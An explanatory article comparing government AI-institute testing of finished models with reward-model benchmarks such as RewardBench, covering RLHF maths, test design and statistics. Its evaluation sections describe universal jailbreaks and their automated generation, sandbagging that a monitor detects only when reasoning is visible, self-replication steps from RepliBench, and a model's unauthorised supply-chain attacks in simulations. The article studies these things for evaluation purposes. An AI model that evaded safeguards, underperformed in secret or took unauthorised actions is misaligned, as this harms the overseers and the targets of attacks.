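# Government AI safety institutes and reward-model benchmarks: competing ways to measure the quality and safety of AI models

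## Background: reward models, benchmarks and government institutes

A government AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models, chiefly for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour that their developers did not intend. A reward-model benchmark is a set of questions that tests a reward model, which is the scoring model a developer uses during training to steer a language model towards answers people like. People cite the results of both as evidence of how good and how safe AI models are, but the two kinds of test examine different models at different stages of development.

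### From a label to a reward model

Suppose someone asks a language model how to get rid of a wasps' nest under the roof, and the model writes two answers. One recommends waiting until dusk and calling a pest controller if the nest is large. The other recommends petrol and a match. A labeller, a person paid to compare such answers, picks the first. Each such choice is a label, and a developer collects many thousands of them. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual variants. Labellers mostly see two answers and mark a win, a loss or a tie, or rate how much better one is, though some developers have them rank four or more at once. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also includes rankings that come from another language model or from automatic checks against a known right answer. Labels from all these sources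 usually end up as trios of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

These labels are noisy because people disagree about which answer is better. Lambert and colleagues note that this disagreement limits reward models' accuracy to between 60 and 70% on the test sets from some earlier projects that used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure described here. A single label therefore means little, and the developer wants the general tendency behind all of them.

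To capture it, the developer takes a copy of the language model, removes the part that produces the next word, and puts in its place a layer that outputs one number. This is the reward model, also called a preference model. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a score. The scores mean nothing at the start, and training gives them a meaning by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning the strengths of two competitors into the chance that one beats the other:

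P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so the predicted chance depends only on the difference between the scores. If the reward model gives the dusk answer 2.0 and the petrol answer 1.0, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the dusk answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and it would be the same if the scores were 102 and 101.

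Training then needs a penalty for wrong predictions, which practitioners call the loss. For one label it is:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The labeller picked the dusk answer, so the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. If she had picked the petrol answer, it would have been about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all the labels. Each label pushes the gap between two scores in favour of the chosen answer, with a strength equal to the probability that the formula gave to the opposite choice. If 100 people compare the wasp answers and 73 prefer dusk, then at a gap of 1.0, 73 labels each push to widen the gap with a strength of 0.27, and 27 labels each push to narrow it with a strength of 0.73. The two totals are equal, so the gap stays at 1.0. A well-fitted reward model therefore reproduces the rate at which labellers prefer one answer to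 another.

A reward model's score has no zero point and no level above which an answer counts as safe. If both answers are dreadful, one still scores higher. Anything that sways the labellers can also affect the scores, as can features that merely tend to accompany good answers. For example, Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between the length of an answer and its reward.

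### Using the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the language model. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt (16, say), the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Each answer the user receives therefore takes N times as much computing.

RLHF, by contrast, changes the language model, which researchers call the policy while it is in training. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. Another network estimates the expected score. The "proximal" part is a rule that removes the gain from moving any probability very far in one update,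 because a large change based on one noisy batch can ruin the policy. The updated policy then writes new answers for the next round. After enough rounds, it should answer the wasp question in the style of the dusk answer without using the reward model.

Small steps add up, though, and over many updates the policy can drift a long way from where it began. This is a problem because the developer fitted the reward model to a particular stock of answers, and its scores for text unlike anything in that stock are closer to guesswork. Push a policy hard enough and it may end up writing odd text that scores highly and reads badly, which is known as over-optimisation. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Instead of the bare score, the algorithm maximises the average of:

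r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

In this expression, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before RLHF began. β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times more likely than the reference model to give an answer, the logarithm is about 2.3, and at β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 from its score. The penalty keeps the policy close to a model that is already fluent and has learned a good deal, and close to the range of answers where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable.

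How near the policy stays to the reference model depends heavily on β. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference model writes only the two wasp answers, each half the time. At β = 1, the best policy gives the dusk answer 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the score gap of 1.0 counts for ten times as much, and the share rises above 99.99%. With a weak penalty, then, even a modest difference in score nearly always determines which answer the policy gives, including when the reward model is wrong. A strong penalty preserves the reference model's habits, good and bad.

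Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts the same algebra to train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. The ratio of π to π_ref serves as an implicit score, which Lambert and colleagues use to test DPO-trained models alongside ordinary reward models.

### Three things to test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of marking them, so that different people can test different models and compare the results. A typical item for a reward model looks like the wasp example. The reward model scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Random scoring gets 50% on RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues built. Most items in its successor, RewardBench 2, have one good answer and three bad ones, so random scoring gets 25% on them.

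This kind of accuracy doesn't measure the margin between scores. A reward model that scores the two answers 2.0 and 1.0 gets the same result as one that scores them 1.01 and 1.00. This hardly matters for best-of-N, because only the order of the scores determines which answer the user sees. But PPO also uses the size of the gaps, so accuracy leaves out something that training uses.

Tests can target the reward model, the finished model or the product. The finished model is the trained language model that writes the answers. The product is the finished model as customers use it, with safeguards such as filters on requests and answers, standing instructions from the company, and limits on who may use which features. People often call the product the "finished model" too, and this is often harmless.

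Safety tests differ depending on whether they examine the reward model, the finished model or the product. If the test concerns a request for working malicious code, an evaluator tests the reward model by giving it a refusal and a piece of attack code and recording which scores higher. To test the finished model, the evaluator sends the request and examines the response, and may also look for ways round the refusals to find out whether any code the model can write would run. To test the product, the evaluator checks whether a determined user could get that code past the filters.

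A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others. The reward model may score the refusal higher while the policy still complies, perhaps because the developer included few such prompts in training, or because the KL penalty kept the policy close to a reference model that complied. If the finished model complies, a filter may still block its answer. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can run the model without the filter. A typical reward model doesn't generate text, so no score on a reward-model benchmark can show whether a language model is capable of helping with a cyberattack.

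Access also differs. Lambert and colleagues set out to survey openly available reward models, which anyone can download and run. The reward models behind commercial chatbots mostly stay inside the companies that trained them, so outsiders have to test the finished model or the product.

### The institutes

Governments have also begun testing AI models, starting with the UK. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government press release of 2 November 2023, announced that the existing Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent institute. It would test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* emphasised chemical and biological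 weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with its 2023 remit, which included bias. The institute began in the part of government responsible for science and technology and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, following a reorganisation set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

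The United States also had an AI Safety Institute, which the UK named as a partner on launch day. It sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The body has since changed its name again, and its official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.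 Reporters were using that name by 12 October 2026, as in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, while older work uses CAISI. Other countries also set up institutes, and an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members included the UK and the United States, first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

### What is in dispute

A developer with enough money could test all three objects, but people disagree about which results deserve weight. Someone who cares most about what a model could help an attacker do will want to test the finished model, with and without its safeguards. There is reason to examine the reward model if the aim is to learn why a model behaves as it does, or to catch a fault before training spreads it, though it is unclear whether a reward model's accuracy predicts much about the policy trained with it.

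Ministers justified the UK institute in 2023 partly by arguing that developers should not be "marking their own homework". But a state body answers to politicians and depends on companies for access to unreleased models. Anyone can inspect academic benchmarks, but they mostly cover publicly available models.

It is unclear whether scores on reward-model benchmarks or government tests reveal much about how safe a model will be in use. A reward model that gets 95% on a benchmark's safety items has ranked the answer its designers preferred first in 95 out of 100 prepared cases. A finished model that refuses every dangerous request in a government test has refused the requests that the testers thought of.

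## The case for government testing of finished models

The institutes start with the person who might use a model to do harm. Someone who wants to break into a company's network will use the finished model, not a reward model. They will connect it to hacking tools, run it again when it fails and look for phrasings that get past its refusals. An evaluator has to do roughly the same things to the same model to find out how much it would help that person.

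Some of that help does not come from training. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools and split a job into steps, and anyone can write a better one after the model is released. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares scaffolds on SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering problems. In late 2024, the average success rate with the best outside scaffold was almost 40% higher than that of the best model with a basic scaffold.

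The institutes want to test models before release partly because some releases are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't patch a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) in the copies other people hold. AISI also argues that the price of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so many cheaper models will later do what only the leading ones can do today, and some of their developers won't add safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and companies time to strengthen their defences, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". They can use that time well only if someone has measured the ability early.

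Developers run such tests too, but unlike AISI, they have products to sell and launch dates to meet, and each knows its own models best. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems (the most advanced of their day), so it could compare competing developers' models on one scale and track results over two years. It can also keep private any material that would be reckless to publish, such as the details of its high-risk tasks.

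### From a risk to a published result

Written guidance for this work is recent and voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI issued in January 2026. The draft covers benchmarks that software can run and mark, with advice on choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), a July guide from the renamed network of institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's text and still links to the January draft. The guide leaves out attacks on safeguards, long tasks that a model carries out with tools, and studies of how a model tends to behave. Those make up much of AISI's work, so the written guidance is most complete for the easier part of testing.

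To design a test, evaluators start with a risk and decide what to measure. "Cyber misuse" is too broad to score. The International Network tells evaluators to write down a measurable definition, and its limits, before they choose any tasks. One such definition might be the ability to take over a whole company network, without human help, from a foothold inside it. Results based on that definition can't show whether a model could gain the foothold itself or succeed against a security team trying to stop it.

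Experts then build the tasks. AISI tests network takeover with "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network with planted weaknesses. It has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours, which provides a human baseline. Without one, a raw score means little. For written questions, AISI sets the baseline by testing people with PhDs or equivalent experience. They scored 38% on its biology set and 48% on its chemistry set, so a model that scores 50% on each has done better than they did.

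Next the institute needs access to the model, which developers give AISI through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model running on someone else's computers. AISI sometimes gets access before release, and sometimes to a version with different safeguards from the public one. Testing through an API can make results inaccurate, because a hosting company may run a compressed copy of the model or configure it badly. The International Network advises evaluators to compare their early scores with the developer's published ones and investigate any large gap.

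A model's first attempt at a task often understates what it can do, so evaluators use elicitation to draw out its best performance. They rewrite instructions, add tools and allow more reasoning. AISI's engineers spent two weeks on this for one model's cyber tests, and its success rate on their development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold, the software built around the model, also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) as an unoptimised one.

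Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities if evaluators tune their instructions on the same questions they use for the reported score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests dividing the tasks three ways. With 100 tasks, an evaluator might explore 3 by hand, tune instructions on 72 and keep 25 unseen for the reported score. Larger task sets need a smaller share for tuning, because the number of tasks in each part matters more than the proportion.

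Test results also depend on the computing budget. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the cap on computing changes which ability a test measures, how difficult a task models can solve, and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with a particular scaffold and budget. A patient attacker with more money might do better, and AISI admits that it may be underestimating the most that models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples) and doesn't use as much computing as it could.

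Testers also need to repeat each task, because the same model can succeed and fail at it under the same conditions. AISI normally makes ten attempts at each task. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty, but Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repetition should be a basic requirement. A model that always fails the same three tasks in every ten has the same 70% success rate as one that fails 30% of the time at random, but users can learn to avoid only the first model's failures. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, although accuracy had risen steadily. Their concern is with people who want to depend on a model. Random failure is much less of an obstacle to an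 attacker who can try again for free.

Evaluators keep a full log of each run and read the strange ones, because a score alone doesn't show why a model passed or failed. A model may have failed because it misread the instructions, put a right answer in the wrong format or didn't try and didn't say so. It may also have succeeded by cheating. Because there are thousands of transcripts, evaluators use another language model to search them, and often to mark the answers. The International Network wants evaluators to check a sample of that model's verdicts against human ones.

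Finally, the institute reports what it found. AISI works with developers to find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards, but it tells the public less. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its results without naming the models or companies, and AISI withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. NIST's draft, by contrast, advises evaluators to consider publishing results item by item and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Withholding methods is reasonable when the task could help someone make a weapon, but outsiders then can't repeat the test and have to trust the institute's score.

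### Ability, safeguards and conduct

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. Evaluators switch off the model's safeguards where they can, because otherwise a low score could mean either that the model was incapable or that it refused. The easiest capability tests are question sets that software can mark. Others have the model write a laboratory procedure or attack a simulated network. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well the groups do.

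A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make a model help with something its developer forbids. Evaluators leave the safeguards on and try to get around them. They look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, and record how many hours an expert needed to find it. The test doesn't measure whether the answers they extract are correct or whether a novice could use them.

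A conduct test examines what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. An evaluator might give the model an ordinary job in a simulated company, make a forbidden action possible and count how often the model takes it. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Realistic conditions matter most in this kind of test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

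People discussing loss of control easily confuse what a model can do with what it tends to do. AISI's RepliBench tests whether a model can perform simplified versions of the steps it would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing from a cloud provider or passing a bank's identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These results measure ability, because the models were told to do the tasks. They don't show that any model tends to copy itself, and AISI had no evidence of one trying to do so unprompted.

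Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test, would undermine capability testing if it were common among models. AISI found that models can do it subtly when told to. It also ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its own past tests and found no written reasoning about underperforming on purpose. This is mildly reassuring at most, because the monitor could only detect sandbagging that was evident in a model's written reasoning or answers.

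### Two years of results, and what replaced them

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, and its main finding is that they improved quickly. In late 2023 the best models almost never finished a software task that would take a person an hour. By mid-2025 they finished such tasks more than 40% of the time. Their success rate on cyber tasks suited to someone early in a security career rose from roughly 10% to 50%, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete a cyber task that normally requires ten years' experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish half the time was doubling about every eight months.

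AISI reports its biology and chemistry scores relative to those of experts, which can mislead a quick reader. In biology, the best models beat the expert baseline of 38% by up to 60%, which means they answered about 61% of the questions correctly. On questions about troubleshooting failed experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models beat them by almost 90%, which puts the models' score a little above 80%.

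The uplift results are more direct evidence of danger, because answering questions is some way from making anything. People without relevant expertise wrote instructions for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the same ratio would put the model group at about 34%. In separate internal studies, AISI found that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use, but struggled to put the sequences together in the right order.

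AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got it to answer questions about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the expert needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new attack. This is the best evidence in the report that developers' work on safeguards makes models harder to jailbreak, though it compares just two models on one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found that other recent models could be broken with basic jailbreaks. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so a more capable model isn't safer by default and still needs deliberate work on safeguards.

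Several of these figures went out of date within months. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level cyber tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described models as still struggling with realistic multi-stage attacks, but the same model went on to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones. By May, according to AISI, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months, and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

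The evidence on safeguards has also changed. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may no longer be the right measure of their strength. The December report had mentioned early evidence that developers could keep open-weight models from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data. AISI's October 2026 study of protein models found that such filtering works but may not last once someone fine-tunes the model. Both findings are reasons to rely less on safeguards and to find out what a model can do without them.

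### Ten runs on one network

The headline results from The Last Ones rest on very few runs. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 steps on average. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's announcement in May that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10, an apparent doubling in a month.

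Each count is only an estimate of a true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if AISI could run the test for ever. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 out of 10, the numerator is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the denominator is 1.384, so the interval is 11% to 60%. For 6 out of 10, the numerator is 0.792 ± 0.359 and the denominator is the same, so the interval is 31% to 83%.

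The interval contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. If the older version's true rate were 60%, ten runs would produce six successes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.55. Three successes would be 1.94 standard deviations below that average, just within the limit of 1.96, so the interval includes 60%.

The two intervals overlap a good deal, but two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap. If the version made no difference, the nine successes would fall at random among the 20 runs, and the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. A split at least this uneven in either direction would happen 37% of the time. It is therefore unclear from the counts alone whether the newer version is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version. At the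 budget of 100 million tokens that The Decoder gives for the April test, that could mean 4 billion tokens per version.

Other evidence does favour the newer version. It solved Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the range as a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, including the earlier Mythos. The average number of steps completed can also help compare the versions, because a count of finished runs is the same whether a model stalls at step 2 or step 31.

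For a government worried about attacks, the difference between 30% and 60% may not matter much. An attacker with a true success rate of 30% who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. At 11%, the bottom of the older version's interval, the chance is still about 69%. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which is true on the range but much less likely against a company that monitors its network.

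More runs would narrow these intervals but would not show how the model would do on other networks. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 introduces NIST AI 800-3, a finished publication that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with almost no uncertainty. But if the ten tasks are a sample from thousands, the model could have scored quite differently on another ten. The standard error is about 17 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from 17% to 83%.

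NIST asks evaluators to state which of these they are estimating and what assumptions they make. For the error bars in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI treats each task as an independent observation, which suits the broader question. The Wilson intervals above apply only to The Last Ones.

NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a method statisticians use widely in other fields. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer equals the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the evaluator estimates both from the results of many models on many questions. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three common benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from plain averaging and had narrower intervals, but the method required more assumptions about the data. It also showed that on GPQA-Diamond,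 a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This complicates reporting progress by difficulty level, as AISI does with its cyber tasks, although NIST didn't examine those tasks.

### The test of Kimi K3

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows how government testing works under time pressure. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before the weights had been published. The evaluators ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

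One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how close the model gets to turning each into a working attack. The milestones range from triggering a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

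On the other test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished one of its ten runs, while the two strongest models finished six and seven. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time against the model that finished six and about 2% against the one that finished seven, so the finished runs alone are only weak evidence that Kimi K3 trails the leaders. The ExploitBench result is much stronger evidence, and UK AISI and CAISI had good reason to place the model well below the frontier.

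They also combined the results into an overall cyber score, using a method related to NIST's mixed model. On this scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would then solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the others and reflects skill at writing exploits more than general cyber ability.

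The evaluators switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability. They did not need to for Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This makes the comparison of ability reasonably fair, but it understates the practical difference for an ordinary user, who gets the American models with their safeguards on.

A model well below the frontier can still be a concern. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones with the same token budget, so Kimi K3 was roughly level with one of Anthropic's leading models from earlier in the year. AISI's wider comparison that July found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, the institutes' tests of closed models give defenders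 about half a year's notice before anyone can download a model with similar cyber abilities.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They did not extend the claim to better-protected targets, because the simulated network used in the test has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published the model's weights.

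## The case for testing reward models directly

A test like the one on Kimi K3 shows what a finished model can do, but not which part of its training gave it a habit or a fault. The people who build reward-model benchmarks want to test an earlier stage, because if the reward model gives high scores to the wrong responses, RLHF will push the policy towards them. Yet when Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024, developers were documenting and testing their policies at length and publishing far less about the reward models behind them. Several of the newer public preference datasets had no test set. Lambert and colleagues hoped that direct tests would show how well reward models work and which values they reflect.

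Testing a reward model directly takes little computing time. On H100 chips, Malik and colleagues can run RewardBench 2 in about 8 minutes on an average reward model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and in about 30 minutes on one with 70 billion. A developer can therefore repeat the test after every change to the training data. Measuring the same change through a full RLHF run would take far more computing time, and its effect would be mixed up with the effects of everything else in the run.

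Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models to see what developers could learn from such tests. They trained one group from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on different sets of preference labels. The best reward model trained on the Tulu labels scored 74.3% on factual questions and 71.3% on a test of staying on topic. With labels from Skywork, another developer of reward models, the scores were 62.9% and 93.7%. Combining the two sets gave 73.3% and 88.9%, close to the better result in each case. A developer who tested only the finished policy would find it much harder to trace a weakness on factual questions to the labels.

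### RewardBench and its ceiling

RewardBench came out in March 2024 from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle. The benchmark's 2,985 pairs of chosen and rejected answers fall into four sections:

- Chat (358 items) has ordinary requests with a clearly better and a clearly worse answer.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions, and wrong answers that look good but respond to a slightly different request.
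- Safety (740) tests for both missing and needless refusals.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code or mathematics against faulty versions.

Reasoning has 984 coding items and 447 mathematical ones, so the benchmark gives extra weight to the mathematics to make the two count equally. A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages results on older public test sets. It has half the weight of the others because its labels are noisy, and because developers could train on the public data that goes with it. The overall score is:

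(Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + ½ × Prior Sets) / 4.5

The leader in June 2024, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2, 97.3 and 74.3 on the five sections, for an overall score of 89.0. Progress had been quick. Starling-RM-34B ranked first in the launch post, Ai2's *RewardBench*, but three months later it was fifth, with 81.4.

By then the ten highest-ranked models all scored above 96% on Chat, so the section barely distinguished between them. Many of its items were easy. In one set of 100, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. According to the notes on RewardBench's leaderboard, the chosen answers in that set average 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646, so a reward model that simply scored longer answers higher would do well. The same model would do badly on the largest set in Chat Hard, where the rejected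 answers average 712 characters and the chosen ones 287. This may partly explain why Chat Hard scores stayed lower.

The prompts were also public, and many came from tests that developers already used. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its training data because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. The reward model trained on the cleaned data still topped the leaderboard when it came out, so the overlap can't have been the only cause of high scores. Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard and warned that many of the top models were unintentionally trained on contaminated data.

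### Building RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 followed in June 2025. It was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, where the programme lists it as *RewardEval*. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 promising prompts and kept 1,865. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The team compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. A benchmark that shared questions with a test of finished models could appear to predict results on that test only because the questions were the same.

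The benchmark has six domains, which differ in where the wrong answers come from and in how carefully anyone checked them.

| Domain | Items | Source of the wrong answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models' ordinary mistakes, and errors that models inserted on instruction | Two language models must agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Answers that break an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tests the rule, and people check the quality |
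| Maths | 183 | Answers that differ from the one most samples reached | People check every item |
| Safety | 450 | Answers that comply where they should not | A language model applies written criteria, and people check every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | People check the method but not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Written by hand with help from AI | People check the items |

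For prompts with precise instructions, all four answers come from the same language model. Otherwise, a reward model might have to compare a poor answer that follows the instruction with an excellent one that doesn't, and it is not obvious which should score higher. The team also dropped the strictest instructions, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because they made the writing worse.

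The factual labels are less reliable. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. But two language models can make the same mistake, and the researchers only spot-checked the remaining items. They also found that reward models had more trouble catching natural mistakes than planted ones. The domain includes both kinds to keep it large enough, so its scores may overstate how well a reward model will perform when most of the mistakes it encounters are natural.

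The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Because the domains differ in size, one precise-instruction item affects the total about three times as much as one Focus item.

### From four scores to a mark

One maths item in RewardBench 2 is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer describes it as acute and scalene, and all three wrong answers describe it as obtuse. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer 2.1 and the wrong ones 0.4, 1.7 and 2.3. It gets no mark, because a wrong answer has the highest score. If the right answer were instead paired with each wrong answer separately, the model would get two of the three pairs right. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits the items into pairs this way, so its RewardBench 2 figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

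Using four answers instead of two leaves more room above chance, but it also lowers the scores of reward models that are no worse than before. Suppose that a reward model prefers the right answer to any single wrong one with odds of k to 1, and that the three wrong answers are equally tempting. Extending the Bradley-Terry formula to four answers gives:

accuracy with two answers = k / (k + 1)

accuracy with four answers = k / (k + 3)

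At k = 1, these equal the chance levels, 50% and 25%. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly has k = 9, so it would score 75% with four answers.

The formula helps explain why, as Malik and colleagues report, models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original benchmark. One of the reward models they trained scored 88.9% on the original. By the formula, the format alone would lower that to 73%, and the model scored 72.6% on RewardBench 2. But leading outside models fell by 20 points or more, and the format alone would lower a score of 93%, for example, by only 11 points. The calculation is rough, partly because Ties uses a different rule, but it fits Malik and colleagues' suspicion that some outside developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark. They suspected this because scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for outside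 models than for the models they had trained themselves.

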